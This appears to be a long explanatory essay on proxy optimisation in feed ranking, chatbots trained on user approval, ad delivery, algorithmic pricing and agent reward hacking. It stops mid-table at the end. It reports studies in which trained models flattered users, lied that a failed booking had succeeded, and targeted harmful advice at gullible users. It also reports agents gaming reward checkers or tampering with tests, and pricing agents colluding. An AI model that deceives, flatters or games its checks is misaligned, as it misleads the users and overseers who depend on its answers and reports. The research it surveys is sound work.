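Changing a feed can sometimes have an effect quickly. Stray and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees in ten days by moving polarising posts down users' feeds on X. The algorithm's replacement may matter more than how long the algorithm is gone, since a chronological feed removes the ranking but still shows the hostile posts.

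Like the platforms' own A/B tests, all these experiments miss any effect of ranking on what politicians and publishers post. They may therefore understate both the harm done by engagement ranking and the benefit of a better ranking method.

Reducing polarisation also meant that users reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds a day more on X. What is good for society can therefore conflict with what users enjoy, even when feeds are no longer optimised for engagement.

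### Whether stated preferences are truer than behaviour

Judging a feed by what users say they value assumes that their answers are a better guide than their clicks. Economists have traditionally assumed the opposite, because people can say whatever makes them look good and may not act on it. Someone who claims to want balanced news but reads gossip every evening may prefer gossip.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engage with and what they say they want. In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but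 had not engaged with the high-quality sources significantly more.

The survey cannot show how common the gap is. Participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with a type of low-quality news to which they gave no more than one coin. But they had ten coins to divide among eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so one coin is hardly a rejection. The researchers also excluded the four people without a gap from the next stage, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap. The instructions encouraged impulse in one task and reflection in the other, which may have widened the difference.

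The next stage gives better evidence of what people want on reflection. Within about a week, 20 participants built a news feed from 15 new posts for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled it even less than randomly generated feeds did, and gave more prominence to trustworthy sources. They were also closer to the participants' coin allocations than the engagement ranking was. The results of the two tasks would probably not have matched if the coins had reflected only a passing wish to impress.

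Most participants preferred the feeds they built themselves and mentioned balance and accuracy as aims. One compared the engagement-ranked feed to a "war zone". But four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company's goal is to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy news but could not tell which sources were reliable.

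These feeds contained a similar mix of political views to the engagement-ranked one, unlike the stated-preference timeline that Milli and colleagues built. The difference may be due to the tasks, since people choosing news for a fictional stranger may think about what a good citizen should read, whereas Twitter users were saying what they wanted to see themselves. Kim and colleagues used fictional people to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but this makes the results a weaker guide to how participants would arrange their own feeds.

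They also concede that it may be impossible to establish people's "true" preferences, and argue only that considered choices are a closer proxy than quick reactions. Epstein and colleagues' data support a more limited answer to the economists. People on X followed, liked and reposted in line with their stated values, but their replies departed from those values. A platform that relies on behaviour therefore still has to decide which behaviour to count and how heavily. Twitter gave a high weight to replies, the signal that agreed least with the others.

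Stated preferences can also predict behaviour that companies care about. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that ranking partly by users' answers to surveys about individual posts can improve retention, the rate at which people keep using a service. Many platforms already train models to predict these answers, although engagement still dominates their rankings.

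## Chatbots trained on user approval

Social networks infer what people want from their behaviour, but chatbot developers can ask them directly. They pay people to compare answers and put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. These judgements are more deliberate than a click, but people usually make them before acting on the answer, so they show whether people liked it but seldom whether it helped. Training on them can produce *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted.

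### From comparisons to a reward signal

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast collection of documents to continue text. Developers first train it to imitate good answers. They then show annotators a conversation with two possible replies and ask which is better. Further training produces millions of replies, too many for annotators to judge, so developers use the annotators' choices to train a *reward model*, which scores each reply by predicting how people would judge it.

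The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Let *x* be the conversation, *y₁* the reply the annotator chose, *y₂* the rejected one, and *r* the score from a reward model with parameters *θ*. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chatbots, give the loss for one comparison as

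L(θ) = −log σ(r(x, y₁; θ) − r(x, y₂; θ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen reply scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the model gives it a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point less, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the annotator's ranking.

Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right. One reply takes the user's side, and the other suggests that the sister had a point. If 60 in 100 annotators prefer the first reply, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores that reply about 0.41 higher than the other. The chatbot is then trained by reinforcement learning, using these scores as the reward. If these were the only two replies and there were no penalty for changing the model, the chatbot would end up taking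 the user's side every time, even though 40 in 100 annotators preferred the other reply. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

In the last stage, the company runs an A/B test of the new version, comparing users' ratings and how much they use it.

Nobody finds out at any stage whether the user and the sister made up. The annotators judge a stranger's quarrel, the user presses thumbs-up before calling the sister, and the A/B test may end within a week. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem. If a relationship improves three months later, a developer can hardly tell which of many replies helped, whereas a thumbs-up applies to a single reply. Approval is a better proxy when the user can check the answer immediately, for example by running code.

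### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with Facebook's points for comments, a change in the relative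 weights can change which reply gets the highest total score, even if no individual score changes.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

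On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and invite some users to try new versions early.

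OpenAI's account of the launch decision is credible because it embarrasses the company, but its account of the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or results from a model trained without the thumbs signal. Most of its promises concern testing rather than training, though a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to change how the company uses feedback by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Early access for volunteers could repeat the original mistake if OpenAI only asks whether they like the model, since users in the A/B tests had liked the sycophantic version.

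### Meta's characters, optimised for engagement

Meta set out to make its chatbots more engaging, whereas OpenAI had made its chatbot more agreeable by accident. Meta's users can create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting in January 2024, the company developed 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch that July and eight after. Nie and colleagues say the goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and depth is the total engagement per person who used them.

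Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and reward models learned to predict the rankings. Such judgements are very subjective. The trained models predicted the annotators' choice about 71 to 73 per cent of the time when three annotators agreed, but only about 60 per cent of the time when tested against one annotator picked at random, which was hardly better than before training.

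The method still worked by Meta's standard. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The share of test replies that broke the characters' instructions also fell, from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8.

Version 12 was the exception. In 70.7 per cent of conversations sampled from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's. The normal win rate was 50 to 65 per cent. But a reward model for internal test conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Training had produced replies that scored well without engaging people, and the model had also begun to overuse emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

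Meta also trained models to predict users' own signals, such as whether they gave a thumbs-up or continued the conversation within ten minutes. It concluded that these signals were unfit for direct use in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over useful questions.
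- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal rewards flattery. Meta compares this to the problem at ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score a reply by recognising the type of conversation.
- Ratings also reflect how satisfied the user already was before the latest reply.

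Meta therefore uses two of these signals only to help select example replies for training. But correcting the reward model is not always enough. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the replies before scoring them, so that emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

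Meta noticed the failure of version 12 because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by making people more dependent would have passed the same test. The company also tracked safety, tone and unnecessary refusals, but its published metrics do not include loneliness, regret or any other effect on users' lives. The gains in engagement therefore do not show whether the characters helped or harmed people.

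### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, provide more direct evidence of harm. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Overall, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people, which appears to mean percentage points because the paper's charts show differences from the human rate. In answers to general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher.

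These rates count only replies that clearly took a side. For general advice, the typical model did so in 885 of 3,027 cases, so the rate excludes most of its replies, but the researchers found the same pattern when they counted other replies too. The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the author of every post chosen, and the models sided with the author in 51 per cent of them. A model that answered at random would side with the author about half the time, so this result alone does not show whether the models were flattering users or judging poorly. The third test provides stronger evidence. In it, the models endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature, again counting only clear replies.

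Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares participants who received support with those who received criticism in the first experiment and the live chat.

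| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The bottom four rows show the kind of feedback that developers collect, and all four favour the supportive chatbot. A company that relied on them would choose the version that made people less willing to apologise. Neither the tone of the reply, friendly or neutral, nor telling participants that a person had written it made a significant difference to how they judged the conflict.

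The comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery alone, because the experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from people giving in to harsh criticism. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The Reddit conflicts avoid that problem if the forum judged them correctly. The study measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they later made amends.

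### Training experiments

Cheng and colleagues show that users reward sycophancy, but they do not show that this reward produced the behaviour of the 11 models. To test whether it did, researchers have to train a model and compare it with the original.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained one of Meta's small, open Llama models in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the model behaved well in almost all cases. After a few rounds, it told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users gave poor ratings when it mentioned the error. It also encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement and rewarded it with good ratings.

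In another version of the experiment, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to give them harmful advice while giving everyone else appropriate answers. This would barely show in an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect it. The researchers had limited success when they added safety examples to the training or used another model to filter out harmful conversations, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

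The simulation shows that ordinary training can produce such targeting if the right cues and rewards are present. The researchers wrote the users' descriptions and decided what the users would reward, so the simulation cannot show how common those cues and rewards are in practice. The GPT-4o episode the following year suggested that at least the milder part of the result, a drift towards agreement, was realistic.

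El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over a simulated audience of twenty people. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. The audience chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning ones. In the version shown below, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their original versions. A separate model checked the messages for problems.

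| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

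Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the bottom row. In the same row, the Llama model became more popular and less misleading, so gaining popularity does not always require misleading people. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

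The audience was artificial, but it shared some preferences with real people. Human participants compared sales pitches from the original and trained Llama models and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

Sycophancy can also increase without any approval signal. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations, had the replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on them. The dataset was modest, at 3,667 message pairs according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

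The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge.

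The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies to check whether any retraining would have had the same effect. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Warmth is therefore the likely cause, although the two sets of replies may have differed in other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and error from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others. A company that gives its chatbot a friendlier personality could make it more sycophantic even if it never trains it on user ratings.

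### Disputes over measuring and suppressing sycophancy

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. They found five main ways of measuring it, including asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and checking whether answers change when users describe themselves. A changed answer may simply reflect an unreliable model in the first case, or sensible personalisation in the second. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic, so they recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests without human judges.

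The criticism of the definitions is fair, but users' perceptions may not be a reliable test either, because people will not report flattery they fail to notice. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair".

Inconsistent methods also make it difficult to tell whether chatbots have improved. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates its tests of the 11 models to between March and August 2025. The newest model was GPT-5, and the version of GPT-4o tested predated the update that OpenAI withdrew. The 49 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate for the chatbots people use in late 2026. A newer model's score is comparable only if the test uses the same prompts and grading rules.

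A low sycophancy score is not enough to show that a model is better, because a chatbot that never changes its mind would also score low. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how often models gave up a correct answer because the user disagreed and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence. They trained four small models to stand firm under pressure. On a fact-checking task, this training cut one Llama model's rate of abandoning correct answers by 33 percentage points. It also cut the model's rate of correcting wrong answers by 54 points when the evidence was in a reference note.

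The trade-off was common but not universal. On questions about obscure people and works, the same training made that model both firmer and better at using evidence. Training for both abilities together helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and task they still did not both improve. The two behaviours relied on many of the same components inside the models, which may explain why they are hard to separate. The largest of the four models had only 8 billion parameters, and the trade-off may be weaker in the much larger models that companies use for their main chatbots.

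## Advertising and pricing systems that leave out third parties

A *third party* is someone affected by a system who is neither its operator nor its user. If a chatbot takes a user's side in a quarrel with their sister, the sister is a third party, and nobody asks her to rate the reply. Third parties can lose out even when a system measures its objective perfectly. An advertiser can count cheap clicks and a shop can calculate its profit, but those figures don't record the people who never see a job advert or who pay more for petrol.

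Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as a weighted average:

welfare = E[w(x) · u(x)]

Here *u(x)* is the benefit that person *x* gets from a decision, and *w(x)* is the weight a planner gives that person. They argue that even training a model for accuracy alone implies a choice of weights, because it treats a correct prediction as worth the same to everyone. By the same reasoning, a system that maximises a shop's profit gives the owner a weight of one and the customers a weight of zero. Better data on profit would not change these weights. A theorem on objectives that leave out some attributes suggests that optimising harder can make the omission more harmful.

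### How an advert finds its audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advert, and the platform decides which of those people do. Whenever a space opens on someone's screen, the platform holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's score:

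total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. In an invented example, an employer bids $2 per click for a job advert aimed equally at men and women. The table leaves out the quality score and shows two ways that only men could end up seeing the advert.

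| Situation | Viewer | Predicted chance of a click | Job advert's total value | Best rival advert | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different predictions | Man | 1.2% | 2.4 cents | 2.0 cents | Job |
| Different predictions | Woman | 0.8% | 1.6 cents | 2.0 cents | Rival |
| Different competition | Man | 1.0% | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents | Job |
| Different competition | Woman | 1.0% | 2.0 cents | 2.2 cents | Rival |

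Because the highest score takes the space, the auction can turn a modest difference into total exclusion. In practice, rivals' bids vary from person to person, so the audience is usually skewed instead. In the second situation, the predictions can be exactly right, and women miss the advert only because another company will pay more for their attention.

### Job and housing adverts

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on Facebook campaigns to test whether Facebook's own choices skew who sees an advert. They advertised 11 kinds of job, targeting the same people at the same time with the same bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. In the most extreme cases, adverts for timber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85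 per cent female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 per cent Black. Some housing adverts reached an audience that was over 72 per cent Black, while others reached one that was 51 per cent Black. All the job adverts faced the same competition, so the differences in their audiences came from how Facebook handled their content.

The researchers also made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that viewers saw only a white square. When the adverts were open to all American adults, Facebook still showed the masculine pictures to an audience that was about 60 per cent male and the feminine ones to an audience about 45 per cent male. Viewers could not have reacted to the hidden pictures, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically. The study cannot rule out that Facebook's guesses about who would click were wrong, which would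 mean it was also mismeasuring its own objective.

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries for careers in science and technology, aimed at all adults. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times, and the gap was particularly wide between the ages of 25 and 44. Yet women were more likely to click, at 0.167 per cent of views compared with 0.131 per cent for men. The gap in views was no smaller in countries with greater equality between the sexes, so the algorithm did not seem to be copying local prejudice.

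Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation is that women cost more to reach. Facebook recommended bidding about 5 cents more for women, when the average recommended bid was 45 cents. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which may explain the higher price. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see other advertisers' bids and call this evidence suggestive. Ali and colleagues' budget experiment supports their explanation. The same advert's audience was over 55 per cent male on the smallest budgets and under 45 per cent male on the largest.

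Publishing the algorithm would have shown only that it was meant to keep advertisers' costs down. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the campaigns because its anti-discrimination rules banned job adverts aimed at one sex.

### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, for discrimination in housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta had to pay the maximum legal penalty of $115,054. It also had to retire a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience and build a system to reduce disparities in who saw housing adverts.

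Meta's Variance Reduction System raises or lowers bids while an advert is running. *Variance* is the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. If that audience is half male and men get 40 per cent of the views, the variance is 10 per cent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the main targets. Variance by sex must be at most 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing adverts, and variance by estimated race must be at most 10 per cent for 81.0 per cent of them. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

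Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical adverts, declaring one of each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 tests without the system and below 10 per cent in all 18 with it. These results probably make the system look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had to estimate the target proportions from the corrected adverts.

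On average, the correction also reduced the number of people the adverts reached by 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching each thousand by 12 per cent. In four of six tests of an advert for a hair product, measured fairness improved even though both of the groups compared saw the advert less.

The compliance measure is also a flawed proxy. It counts views rather than viewers, so an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Meta could also meet the 81 per cent target for race while exempting the largest 19 per cent of adverts, which accounted for 79 per cent of all views in a sample of political adverts. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did this, but they did find that the system was much weaker when Meta voluntarily extended it to job and credit adverts. The hair advert's audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the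 system, 55 to 60 per cent when the advert was declared as a job or credit advert, and 43 to 44 per cent when it was declared as a housing advert.

Changing an advertising campaign's objective can sometimes balance its audience as much as splitting the budget between groups does. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) compared two Google campaigns for a state agency's website for entrepreneurs. The campaigns had the same settings, except that one maximised clicks on the advert and the other maximised further clicks within the site. Among viewers whose gender Google had inferred, 55.0 per cent were men in the first campaign and 48.6 per cent in the second. Splitting the first campaign's budget between men and women reduced the male share to 52.2 per cent, but each view cost more.

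### Two sellers that learn to charge more

Shoppers are third parties to the software that sets prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether two pricing programs would learn to keep prices high without communicating (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026).

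Two sellers offer competing products that cost 1 to make. In each round, both choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Seller *i* then wins this share of the customers:

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither. The table applies the formula to three prices, assuming that both sellers charge the same.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Customers who buy nothing |
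|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.473 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Average price after training | 1.775 | 0.322 | 17% |
| Price a monopolist would set | 1.925 | 0.337 | 27% |

The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller remembers only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible situations. For every situation *s* and price *p*, it stores an estimate *Q(s, p)* of its future profits, in which each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. After a round, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged, where *s′* is the new situation:

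Q(s, p) ← 0.85 · Q(s, p) + 0.15 · [profit + 0.95 · max Q(s′, p′)]

At first the sellers often try prices at random, then less and less, until they always choose the price with the highest estimate.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.775 and each earns 0.322 a round, which is worth 6.44 in total with future rounds discounted. One seller tries 1.60 and earns 0.353 that round, but the rival then lowers its own price, and the new situation is worth only 6.2 to the first seller. Adding that round's profit to the discounted value of the new situation gives 0.353 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.243. If the seller's old estimate for the price cut was 6.40, it falls to about 6.38. The seller becomes less likely to cut its price again, even though it made more money that round, and the calculation leaves out what customers saved.

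By the end of training, prices in the replication were on average two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had also forced one trained seller to undercut the other for one round. The rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level, which the researchers interpreted as punishment followed by forgiveness. The replication found the same pattern, with prices taking about five rounds to recover. In 92 per cent of pairs, the seller that cut its price first lost more than it gained.

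Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that this is punishment, because the rival usually also lowered its price after a forced price *rise*. They also calculated each seller's best strategy against its rival's fixed behaviour, and found it would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. A real threat of punishment would have made that strategy unprofitable. They conclude that prices stay high because the sellers stop experimenting before they discover more profitable strategies.

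Shoppers are worse off under either explanation. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) defines a failure between several systems as one in which a system itself gets a worse outcome. High prices would not meet this definition, because both sellers earn more than they would under competition.

### Whether real sellers could do this

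The obvious objection is that the simulated sellers learn far too slowly. The replication trained each pair of sellers for two million rounds. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 228 years to complete that many, and one that changed them every minute would take almost four years.

A shop could train its software in a simulation first, but the software would then face an unfamiliar rival. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs and switched off learning, prices fell to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the original experiment, sellers that kept learning partly restored the high prices over tens of thousands of rounds, which would take weeks at one round a minute. The high prices also depended on sellers having few prices to choose from. With the same amount of training, prices reached 24 per cent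 of the way to the monopoly level when sellers had 100 options, compared with 64 per cent when they had 15.

The objection is strong against this algorithm, but other methods are less demanding. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, sellers using neural networks learned to collude faster than sellers using Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler software, which estimates demand and then picks the most profitable price, can also settle on prices above the competitive level without any threats. Simulation results differ on how robust the effect is. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) notes that collusion can collapse when algorithms meet new opponents, but finds that it can increase when sellers have unequal technology.

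Language models largely avoid the training problem because they can set prices from written instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told agents based on GPT-4 to pursue long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in wording substantially changed how high the prices went. If rival shops use the same model, their prices may also move together because the model works out each shop's price in a similar way. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites work by Cao and Hu showing that a shared AI model can produce prices above the competitive level.

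The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated that adopting it raised stations' margins by 9 per cent on average, but only where they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is consistent with the software learning gradually. But the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, and could not see what the software did. It is also unclear how common learning software is among sellers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their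 algorithms as self-learning.

### The law on algorithmic pricing

American competition law bans agreements to fix prices, but not high prices themselves. Recent cases have therefore concerned rivals that use the same software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing program. The Justice Department had a stronger case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents using landlords' confidential data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' confidential data to set current rents, and would train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm in a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing others to adopt its recommendations.

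None of these rules clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to charge more without any contact between their owners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their results make it harder to treat such a pair as having an agreement, because they found no pricing rule by which either seller enforces the high price. They suggest that regulators could monitor the prices themselves. Disrupting established pairs, for example by bringing a new competitor into the market, might also help, but only until the programs learn to charge high prices again.

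## AI agents that pass the test without doing the task

In *reward hacking*, a system scores well on its literal objective without achieving what its designers intended. Even the operator can lose out, whereas pricing software that learns to keep prices high still earns its owner a profit. The clearest examples come from *agents*, systems that take a series of actions, such as steering a boat in a game or editing a program's files. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, with an automatic checker, such as a game's score counter or a set of software tests, deciding the reward. Training makes any behaviour that satisfies the checker more likely, whether or not it accomplishes the task.

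### The boat race of 2016

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score. The team had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

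DeepMind (2020), an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, treats the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping makes learning easier, because an agent acting at random may never reach the finish. It can also change which behaviour scores best, unless the rewards are "potential-based". In that scheme, designers give every position *s* a potential *Φ(s)*, such as the distance covered along the course, and reward a move from *s* to *s′* with

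F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where *γ* is the discount applied to future rewards. If there is no discount, *γ* is 1. A boat that advances from 300 to 340 metres then gains 40 points and loses them again if it drifts back, so a full circle earns nothing. In the lagoon, each circle earned the value of three more targets.

OpenAI suggested that agents could instead learn from human demonstrations or feedback, although rewarding human approval has since helped to produce sycophantic chatbots. For software tasks, developers have mostly kept automatic checkers, because it is easy to test a program by running it.

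### Why hard tasks encourage shortcuts

A coding agent's checker usually runs the agent's code and compares the results with the correct answers. Working code will pass, but an agent may also pass by tampering with the tests or finding where the answers are stored.

Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 1 of every 100 attempts, and the shortcut always passes the test. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each approach by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent. The table shows how often the agent takes the shortcut on hard problems, where honest attempts pass 5 per cent of the time, and on easy ones, where they pass 90 per cent.

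| Rounds of training | Shortcuts on hard problems | Shortcuts on easy problems |
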